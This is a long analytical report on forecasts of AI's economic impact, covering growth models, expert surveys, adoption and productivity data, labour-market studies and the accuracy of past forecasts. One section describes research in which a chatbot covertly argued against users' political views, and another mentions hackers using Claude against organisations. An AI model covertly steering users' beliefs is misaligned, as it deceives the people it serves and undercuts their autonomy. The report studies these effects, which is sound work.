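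Doubling each of three inputs multiplies the result by eight, so modest disagreements about each one produce very different forecasts. Most similar calculations by other economists give results between those in the first and third rows. In their literature review, Karger and colleagues report that an OECD team estimates a total factor productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points, and that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points a year.

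Even with free AI labour for every task in the economy (the bottom row), the formula gives 4.4 percent a year for a decade, and nothing more after that. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so this figure shouldn't be taken literally and is certainly too low. But it shows that this method can't produce a forecast of 20 percent growth, whatever the inputs. The formula counts only what the economy saves on work it already does, and leaves out work that nobody does today because there aren't enough people.

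### When AI adds workers

Growth models that predict explosive growth start from the limited supply of workers. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more people, so each extra machine eventually adds less than the last because there are too few people to run it. If AI can do people's work, the economy can add labor by making chips. More output then pays for more chips, which do more work and raise output further. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, say that this feedback drives explosive growth across a range of standard models.

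Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most detailed public model of the process. In the model, investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which let "digital workers" do more tasks. Part of the extra output is then reinvested in AI, and any task can be automated with enough computing. Epoch AI reports that growth during the transition is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year. With the default settings, annual growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent once AI has automated 50 to 70 percent.

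This is surprising, because most production needs many tasks done together. A hospital that could do all its paperwork for free would still need nurses. In what economists call a Baumol effect, the tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of costs and limit total output. GATE represents this with a number, ρ, which describes how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Its default is −0.65, and more negative values mean tighter bottlenecks.

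With that value it is easy to work out how much a partly automated economy could gain at most. Suppose all tasks matter equally, AI does a fraction *f* of them in unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Effective labour, meaning the combined output of people and AI at all tasks, then grows by a factor of (1 − *f*)^−2.54, where 2.54 is 1.65 ÷ 0.65. If the displaced workers never find other work, the exponent is −1.54:

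| Tasks AI has automated | Largest gain if displaced workers move | Largest gain if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's figure) | 1.13 times | 1.08 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Much of the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's comes from the share of tasks they assume AI will automate. If AI automates only 4.6 percent of tasks, as Acemoglu assumes, even unlimited AI labour can raise effective labour by only 13 percent, so a model like GATE would also predict a modest effect. Karger and colleagues similarly argue that sceptics and optimists in the wider literature partly agree about the mechanisms but apply them to very different amounts of automation.

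Forecasts of annual growth also depend on how quickly AI is assumed to spread across tasks. A 2.5-fold gain means growth of about 35 percent a year if AI takes three years to reach 30 percent of tasks, and about 3 percent a year if it takes thirty. GATE assumes a planner who invests to maximise everyone's lifetime consumption. This planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, more than 25 times what companies invest even now, so AI spreads quickly in the model. With its default settings, GATE also predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

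Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in their model by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are uncertain how far automation could go, and that displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth is still 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. They conclude that nobody should be confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain.

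GATE's robustness tests are less reassuring than they sound, because none of them models a delay in deployment. The model assumes that software can replace people at physical tasks without robots, and it has no separate step in which firms learn to use what AI can do. Its results are therefore best read as showing what happens if deployment is easy. However, the technical paper on *GATE* acknowledges that the model may be too conservative because it leaves out AI's effect on research in general, such as the development of new drugs and materials.

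### When AI also does the research

Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from AI to be temporary unless it automates the production of ideas, because automating a task cuts its cost only once, while a steady flow of new ideas can raise productivity every year. In some models, growth keeps accelerating if AI does the research and the resulting growth funds more AI.

Whether AI makes economic growth explode depends on bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews the main models. In models by Charles Jones and others, some steps in research are hard to improve, and these "weak links" keep growth bounded however good AI gets at the other steps. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

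The formula above helps show how both can be right. Each time AI takes over about 24 percent of the tasks that people still do, the ceiling on effective labour doubles. If that happens every year, the ceiling doubles every year, even though there is always a bottleneck. If automation stalls at 90 percent, the gains stop at 345-fold, and the economy would be extremely rich but its growth would not accelerate endlessly. So the dispute is about whether there are tasks that AI will be unable to take over for decades. Clinical trials are a plausible example, because they take time to run however clever their designer is.

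*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. Improvements in capability let AI do more kinds of research task, while improvements in efficiency let the same chips run more automated researchers. If capability doesn't improve, people become the limiting factor. Efficiency has to improve too, because otherwise the number of automated researchers is fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth as ideas get harder to find. AI could meet both conditions inside an AI company and still be unable to do enough of the work in the rest of the economy, since software research doesn't involve nursing or clinical trials. Rapid progress inside Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore weak evidence for a boom elsewhere.

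### Asking experts

Experts can consider factors that no model includes. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

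Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 121, or about one in 40, are in the final sample. Only two of the economists who took part came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, and the participating economists were younger and more European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location had little effect on the results, but there is no way to adjust for any unusual interest in AI among the participants.

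Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45 percent and the rapid one 12.6 percent.

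The slow scenario already looks dated for programming, since the best models' time horizons are well past one working day. But METR measures those horizons on tasks that are tidier than freelance jobs, and the scenarios also cover robots, which are much further from what the scenarios describe. A separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey's respondents did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

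These are the economists' median forecasts:

| Measure (US) | Recent level | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly productivity growth (total factor) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
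| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

Growth of 3.5 percent would be high for a rich country but not new, since the US economy grew about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of US wealth in 1939. The AI experts expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, 5.3 percent by 2050, but their forecast was still far below GATE's.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They compare the 55 percent labor force participation rate forecast for that scenario with the 59.2 percent that economists expect if progress is slow. Applying the 4.2-point gap to today's 270 million people aged 16 and over gives about 11 million, which they round down. The estimate actually counts people who have stopped working or looking for work, some of whom may have retired early because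 they could afford to.

The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists are. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent. Pooling all the economists' answers gives roughly a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force, far below any level in modern US history. A government that plans only for the median ignores that risk.

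The economists preferred relatively mild policies. Retraining for displaced workers had the most support, at 71.8 percent, and they expected it to raise labor force participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario. Several doubted that retraining could keep up if AI improved faster than people could learn new jobs. More generous unemployment insurance had 62.3 percent support, although the economists expected it to have no effect on growth or participation. Some valued it simply as a way to keep society stable. Only 37.4 percent of the economists supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, compared with 47.9 percent of the public. The economists expected it to lower participation by two percentage points.

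### Whether the economists' reasons hold if AI can do the work of deployment

Economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI but still forecast ordinary growth. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, climate change, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. According to Karger and colleagues, some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

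In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for productivity growth in 2030 is 2 percent a year, one point above the recent rate. In Acemoglu's formula, AI would add roughly that extra point if it halved the labour cost of 40 percent of tasks over ten years. But the scenario describes AI that beats people at most tasks, for the same cost or less. Either the economists expect adoption to take much longer than a decade, or they expect other problems to cancel much of the gain, or they didn't fully imagine the scenario. Karger and colleagues suspect the last is part of the explanation, because the survey displayed historical data prominently and may have anchored people to it.

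The analogy with electricity is weakest where adopting AI is office work. Factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after engineers had redesigned the buildings around them, which the motors could not help with. A company that adopts AI has to connect it to old software, document procedures that staff know but have never written down, test the results and train staff. An AI that surpasses every freelance software engineer could do much of this work.

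That would shorten the delay without removing it. Suppose a company needs ten years to reorganise, six of them for work that AI could do and four for regulatory approval, negotiations with staff and construction. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the whole process takes 4.6 years. If AI does it instantly, the process still takes four. In the earlier calculation, automating 30 percent of tasks could raise effective labour 2.5-fold at most. That is about 9 percent a year over ten years, or about 22 percent a year over 4.6 years. The split between six years and four is invented and would differ greatly between a software company and a hospital, but the forecast depends heavily on it.

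The demographic reasons for slow growth also weaken in the rapid scenario. An ageing population and low immigration slow growth by leaving an economy short of workers, and in this scenario AI substitutes for workers. They still matter in jobs that people want a human to do, such as much of the care of the elderly.

Shortages of chips and power are stronger reasons to expect slow growth despite rapid AI progress. The scenario requires AI to cost no more than a person at each task, but it doesn't specify how many copies the world's data centres can run at once. AI could help to design power plants and fill in the permit applications, but people would still have to pour the concrete, at least until there are enough capable robots. Laws, liability and public resistance may be the strongest reasons, because they reflect what people will accept and could intensify if AI starts to displace workers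 quickly. An economist who expects rapid AI progress but growth of only 3.5 percent must therefore attribute most of the delay to construction, chips and politics, since AI could do much of the other work.

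## How quickly does capability turn into real effects?

Economists who forecast ordinary growth despite rapid AI progress mostly assume that firms will adopt AI slowly. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so there is now plenty of data on how many people and firms use AI, and some evidence of its effects.

### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI's products had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and 1.2 billion by September. Alphabet reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These totals aren't directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week.

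Surveys give a better idea of how much people use AI at work. The polling company Gallup surveys US employees every quarter, and *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) covers the third quarter of 2026. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (IBTimes UK, 2026) has the latest result. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June. Economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate the share of working hours that involve generative AI, and *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (Exame, 2026) reports their estimate for August.

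| Measure | Latest figure |
| --- | --- |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| US businesses that use AI | 25% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey that report any effect on operating profit | 37% |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 5.3% |

A larger share of organisations report an effect on profits in McKinsey's survey than use AI at all in the Census Bureau's, because the two surveys cover very different organisations. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI, and more than a third work for organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size, and most US businesses are very small.

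Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys from late 2025, which estimate that 18 percent of firms use AI, 41 percent of workers use it, and 78 percent of the labour force works at a firm that uses it. Allen thinks firm size is the main reason for the differences. About 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Large firms also use AI more. In May 2026, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

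But firm size explains only part of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census Bureau's data by employment, which raises the figure from 18 to only 32 percent. Most of the remaining gap must come from who answers and how they understand the question. The 78 percent comes from senior executives, who may feel pressure to say they use AI. Allen suspects that people answering the Census Bureau report only substantial use.

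The choice of sample can matter even more. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme use AI. The Census Bureau's figure for firms with four or fewer employees is under 20 percent.

A forecaster should therefore follow one survey over time instead of comparing different ones. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of US employees who use AI at work rose from 45 to 53 percent, and the share who use it daily rose from 10 to 16 percent. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the 2025 figures. The Census Bureau's figure rose from 18 to 25 percent in about a year. Its older data can't extend this trend, because in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function.

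### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

Generative AI has reached people faster than personal computers or the internet did. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that 54.6 percent of US adults under 65 used generative AI nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. About 20 percent used personal computers three years after IBM's first mass-market model in 1981, and about 30 percent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. At work, however, people had adopted generative AI only about as fast as the personal computer, according to an earlier paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024).

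The comparison with personal computers favors AI because AI is so easy to try. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, but a personal computer cost thousands of dollars in the early 1980s, so most people who bought one planned to use it a lot.

Most people who use AI at work use it for only a small part of the job. According to Exame, the monitoring-software company ActivTrak found that 57 percent of AI users spent less than 1 percent of their working hours in AI tools. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but less than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by a majority of the people who do them. Google's data, reported in Richter's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026), show that in the median occupation where people use Google's AI at all, they use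 it for 21 percent of tasks.

The share of working hours that involve generative AI fell from 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 5.3 percent in the third. One quarter's fall in a survey may be noise, but AI use isn't growing as fast as AI capability.

### What happens to productivity

Measuring how much time AI saves is hard, even for programmers, who use it more than almost anyone. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do. METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, but METR found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had sped them up by about 20 percent.

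METR repeated the trial with newer tools and estimated an uplift of 1.2 for ten of the original developers and 1.04 for 47 new ones. Neither estimate rules out that AI made no difference. Some developers refused to take part, and METR found that 30 to 50 percent of those who stayed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

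Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two. AI would save 22 percent of the time overall, but if the developer leaves out the two tasks where it helps most, METR will measure a saving of 5 percent.

Benchmarks can also overstate how useful a model is in practice. SWE-bench Verified gives models real programming problems from open-source projects and scores their code with automatic tests. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A model that scores 80 percent might therefore write acceptable code for only about 40 percent of the problems. However, the models had no chance to revise their code after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would.

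Some of the largest gains are in projects that programmers would hardly have attempted before. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. With one engineer supervising, Claude rewrote the original's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer did most of this work with a team's support, and that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

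These rewrites are strong evidence of what AI can do in favourable conditions. They are weaker evidence about ordinary programming, because in a rewrite the old program shows what the new one should do, which makes mistakes much easier to find. Companies are also more likely to publicise a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned.

Across the economy, workers report much smaller savings. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), an official data series, shows that generative AI saved US workers 1.6 percent of their working hours in early 2025, 2.2 percent in early 2026, and 2.1 percent by August 2026, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. Since people used AI for 5.3 percent of their hours, each hour with AI saved them about 24 minutes. These figures rely on workers' own estimates, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

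Executives report even smaller effects. 24 часа's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) reports a survey of almost 9,000 executives in seven countries, in which 78 percent of firms used AI but the executives thought it had raised productivity by only about 0.2 percent a year over three years. In McKinsey's survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the share reporting any effect on their organisation's profits was 37 percent, about the same as a year earlier.

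Time saved on one task often doesn't increase a company's profits. A person who finishes a report early may spend the saved time checking it or waiting for someone else's approval. In Gallup's survey, about half of frequent AI users spent less time gathering information, but 21 percent spent more time reviewing and correcting work, and 83 percent spent as long in meetings as before. AI's costs also reduce profits. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said these costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

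There are some early signs of larger effects. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. They couldn't establish that AI was the cause, and industries that were already improving quickly may have been more ready to adopt it.

### What has happened to jobs

Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are a poor measure of its effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of them announced in the US between May 2023 and October 2026. A monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI's real effect on jobs can't have changed that much in six months. The count mostly tracks the reasons employers choose to give, and it leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill.

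Payroll records avoid both problems. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers from the payroll company ADP. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed group, so they found no sign of widespread job losses.

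Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 this gap was 15 percent. The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and older workers had no comparable gap.

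Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require. Something other than AI could be hurting recent graduates, or AI could be hurting them by doing the kind of work they learned to do. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms. The 19 percent also isn't a count of lost jobs. If young people who couldn't find work as programmers took less exposed jobs instead, they lowered employment in the exposed occupations and raised it in the less exposed ones.

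Still, several of the rival explanations fit the data badly. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the data can't show how much.

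Danish data point to much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations on their use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for people who used chatbots and people who didn't, and made a similar comparison between workplaces. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time on average, but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The results were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent.

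This design is better at isolating the effect of using AI, because it compares people in the same occupations who did and didn't use it. But it can miss the drop in junior hiring that worries Brynjolfsson and colleagues. People who were never hired don't appear in the data as workers who adopted a chatbot, and a firm that has adopted little AI may still hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to improve. The Danish data also end in 2024, before companies had useful coding agents. Strict employment laws probably don't explain the difference, since Danish employers can hire and fire fairly easily.

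In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs*, from the news site Axios, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Burning Glass attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

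This estimate is the weakest of the three as evidence about AI. It compares employment with a trend line instead of with employment among similar workers less affected by AI, so the 1.5 million includes the effects of everything else that has changed office work since the pandemic, such as higher interest rates and overhiring in 2021. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised around it.

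Employers' accounts suggest that AI's direct effect on jobs is still small, but that it falls mostly on beginners. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports on an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, in which 11 percent of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of other firms. A third of the AI-using firms that made cuts, or less than 4 percent of all firms using AI, said AI played some part. Among those firms, 47 percent said inexperienced staff had suffered more, and 9 percent said the opposite.

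Some occupations have changed much more than the average. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in US call centres is 39 percent below its trend. Total employment could stay normal for years while a few occupations shrink quickly, so a forecaster looking for early signs of displacement should track particular jobs and hiring.

### A persuasive machine with little influence

Persuasion is an especially clear example of how a strong ability can have a weak effect. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results don't necessarily mean that whoever controls a popular chatbot can change what its users believe.

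In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 participants. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved them by 21 points.

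The chatbot could clearly persuade people, so the small effect seems to come from how they used it. Few people ask about economic policy while using a chatbot for everyday tasks, and a passing remark gives it much less opportunity to persuade them than a whole conversation. Tests of ability put the argument in front of people, so they skip the step of getting people's attention, which is necessary in ordinary life.

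One experiment on one policy doesn't show that covert persuasion is harmless. A shift of one percentage point can decide a close election, and a company with a billion users could reach far more people than any canvassing campaign. People may also be easier to influence on subjects they know less about, or by a chatbot they see as a friend.

### Why diffusion might set the pace

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other steps.

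Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Developers can discover such failures only in real-world use, and a hospital can't safely learn from a million mistakes as a program can in a simulation. Driverless cars took 15 years to go from finishing DARPA's desert race to carrying the public.

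Electricity is the usual precedent. The economic historian Paul David writes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900. Early adopters often replaced the factory's steam engine with one big motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

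The productivity J-curve, a theory by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a useful technology can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year, or $10 million in total. It adopts AI, which makes people 3 percent more productive, and assigns five employees to redesign how the firm works full-time. The other 95 produce $9.79 million, so measured productivity falls by 2 percent. The new way of working is a valuable asset, but the statistics mostly don't count it as output. If the redesign later makes all 100 people 15 percent more productive than they were before AI, output rises to $11.5 million, and productivity seems to jump for no obvious reason.

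This theory is hard to test because weak results today fit it whether or not large gains are coming. If it is right, firms that redesign their work should do better, and McKinsey's survey offers some support for this. The 6 percent of respondents whose organisations get the most profit from AI are more likely than others to report having fundamentally changed how work is done. But that 6 percent share has stayed flat for a year, so there is no sign yet that many firms have reached the rising part of the curve.

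Recent trends support Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. But the share of working time that AI saved grew by only a third in the year to early 2026. The economist Raghuram Rajan makes the same point in Mint, writing that AI can solve famous mathematical problems but his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer.

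### Whether AI could spread faster than electricity

The slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to how soon people will get access to AI. Factories had to buy motors and wait for power lines, but AI can reach people through software they already have. Google added Gemini to its Workspace office software and raised the subscription price, by 16.7 percent for Richter's company. Updates like this can give millions of people a new ability overnight, and a better model can replace an older one without users having to learn anything new.

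Access to AI has so far had less effect on how organisations work. Most people with AI tools use them lightly, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. This could change quickly if AI becomes good enough to do whole jobs inside existing software, since employers could then benefit without reorganising much.

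AI may also make its own deployment easier. For example, the Bun and GitHub rewrites suggest that old software is becoming a much smaller obstacle. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

People still do much of the work of deploying AI, however. According to Rajan, Anthropic has started a joint venture called Ode that places its engineers inside other companies to help them use AI. Anthropic would have little reason to send engineers if AI could already deploy itself. If AI learns to do so, adoption should speed up noticeably, and one of the first signs would be a faster rise in the share of working hours that involve AI. No such acceleration had appeared by August 2026, although surveys from the summer provide little evidence about the stronger models released in the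 autumn.

Misuse is a concern even without either of these replies, because some harms don't depend on wide adoption. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers didn't have to wait for banks or hospitals to adopt AI. Some benefits could arrive in the same way. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, might need only one mathematician with access to a strong enough model.

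Slow diffusion can even make such harms worse, because an attacker needs only one working system, while defences have to reach every potential target. A hospital that takes three years to replace its old software avoids clumsy early uses of AI in medicine, but during those years it is exposed to anyone who uses AI to find the software's flaws.

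## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Enough numerical predictions about AI have now reached their target dates to check how good the forecasters were. The usual standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 20 percent of the events they call 20 percent likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Forecasts of AI's capabilities have a different record from forecasts of its effects on society, so it makes sense to score them separately.

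### Forecasts of capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters to make predictions about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, and to try to change each other's minds. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, which the institute scored in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows how likely the two groups had considered four AI results that then happened:

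| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, but this is too low because the results weren't independent. Fast progress in language models was behind all four. The chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' estimates implied at most a 2.3 percent chance of this combination, and the experts' at most 8.6 percent.

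The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual, but it didn't beat the trend rule. These results only modestly support extrapolating trends in AI, because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

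AI researchers have been slow to expect progress too. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50 percent chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved one year earlier over the six years that included GPT-3's release, then 13 years earlier in the year that included ChatGPT's.

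It's hard to say what the researchers had learned between 2022 and 2023, when their forecast changed by 13 years. Their predicted dates for AI to manage 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers asked to name the year by which machines had a 50 percent chance of doing everything put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 13-year change that followed ChatGPT's release, but wording alone can't explain the change because Grace and colleagues used both wordings every time.

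### What the LEAP panel got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel, LEAP, that makes forecasting errors easier to trace. It surveys 339 experts every month, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

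In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the experts predicted, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, and the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two. Earlier models had already solved three between them. Five correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 12 to 62 percent, so the experts' forecasts were probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

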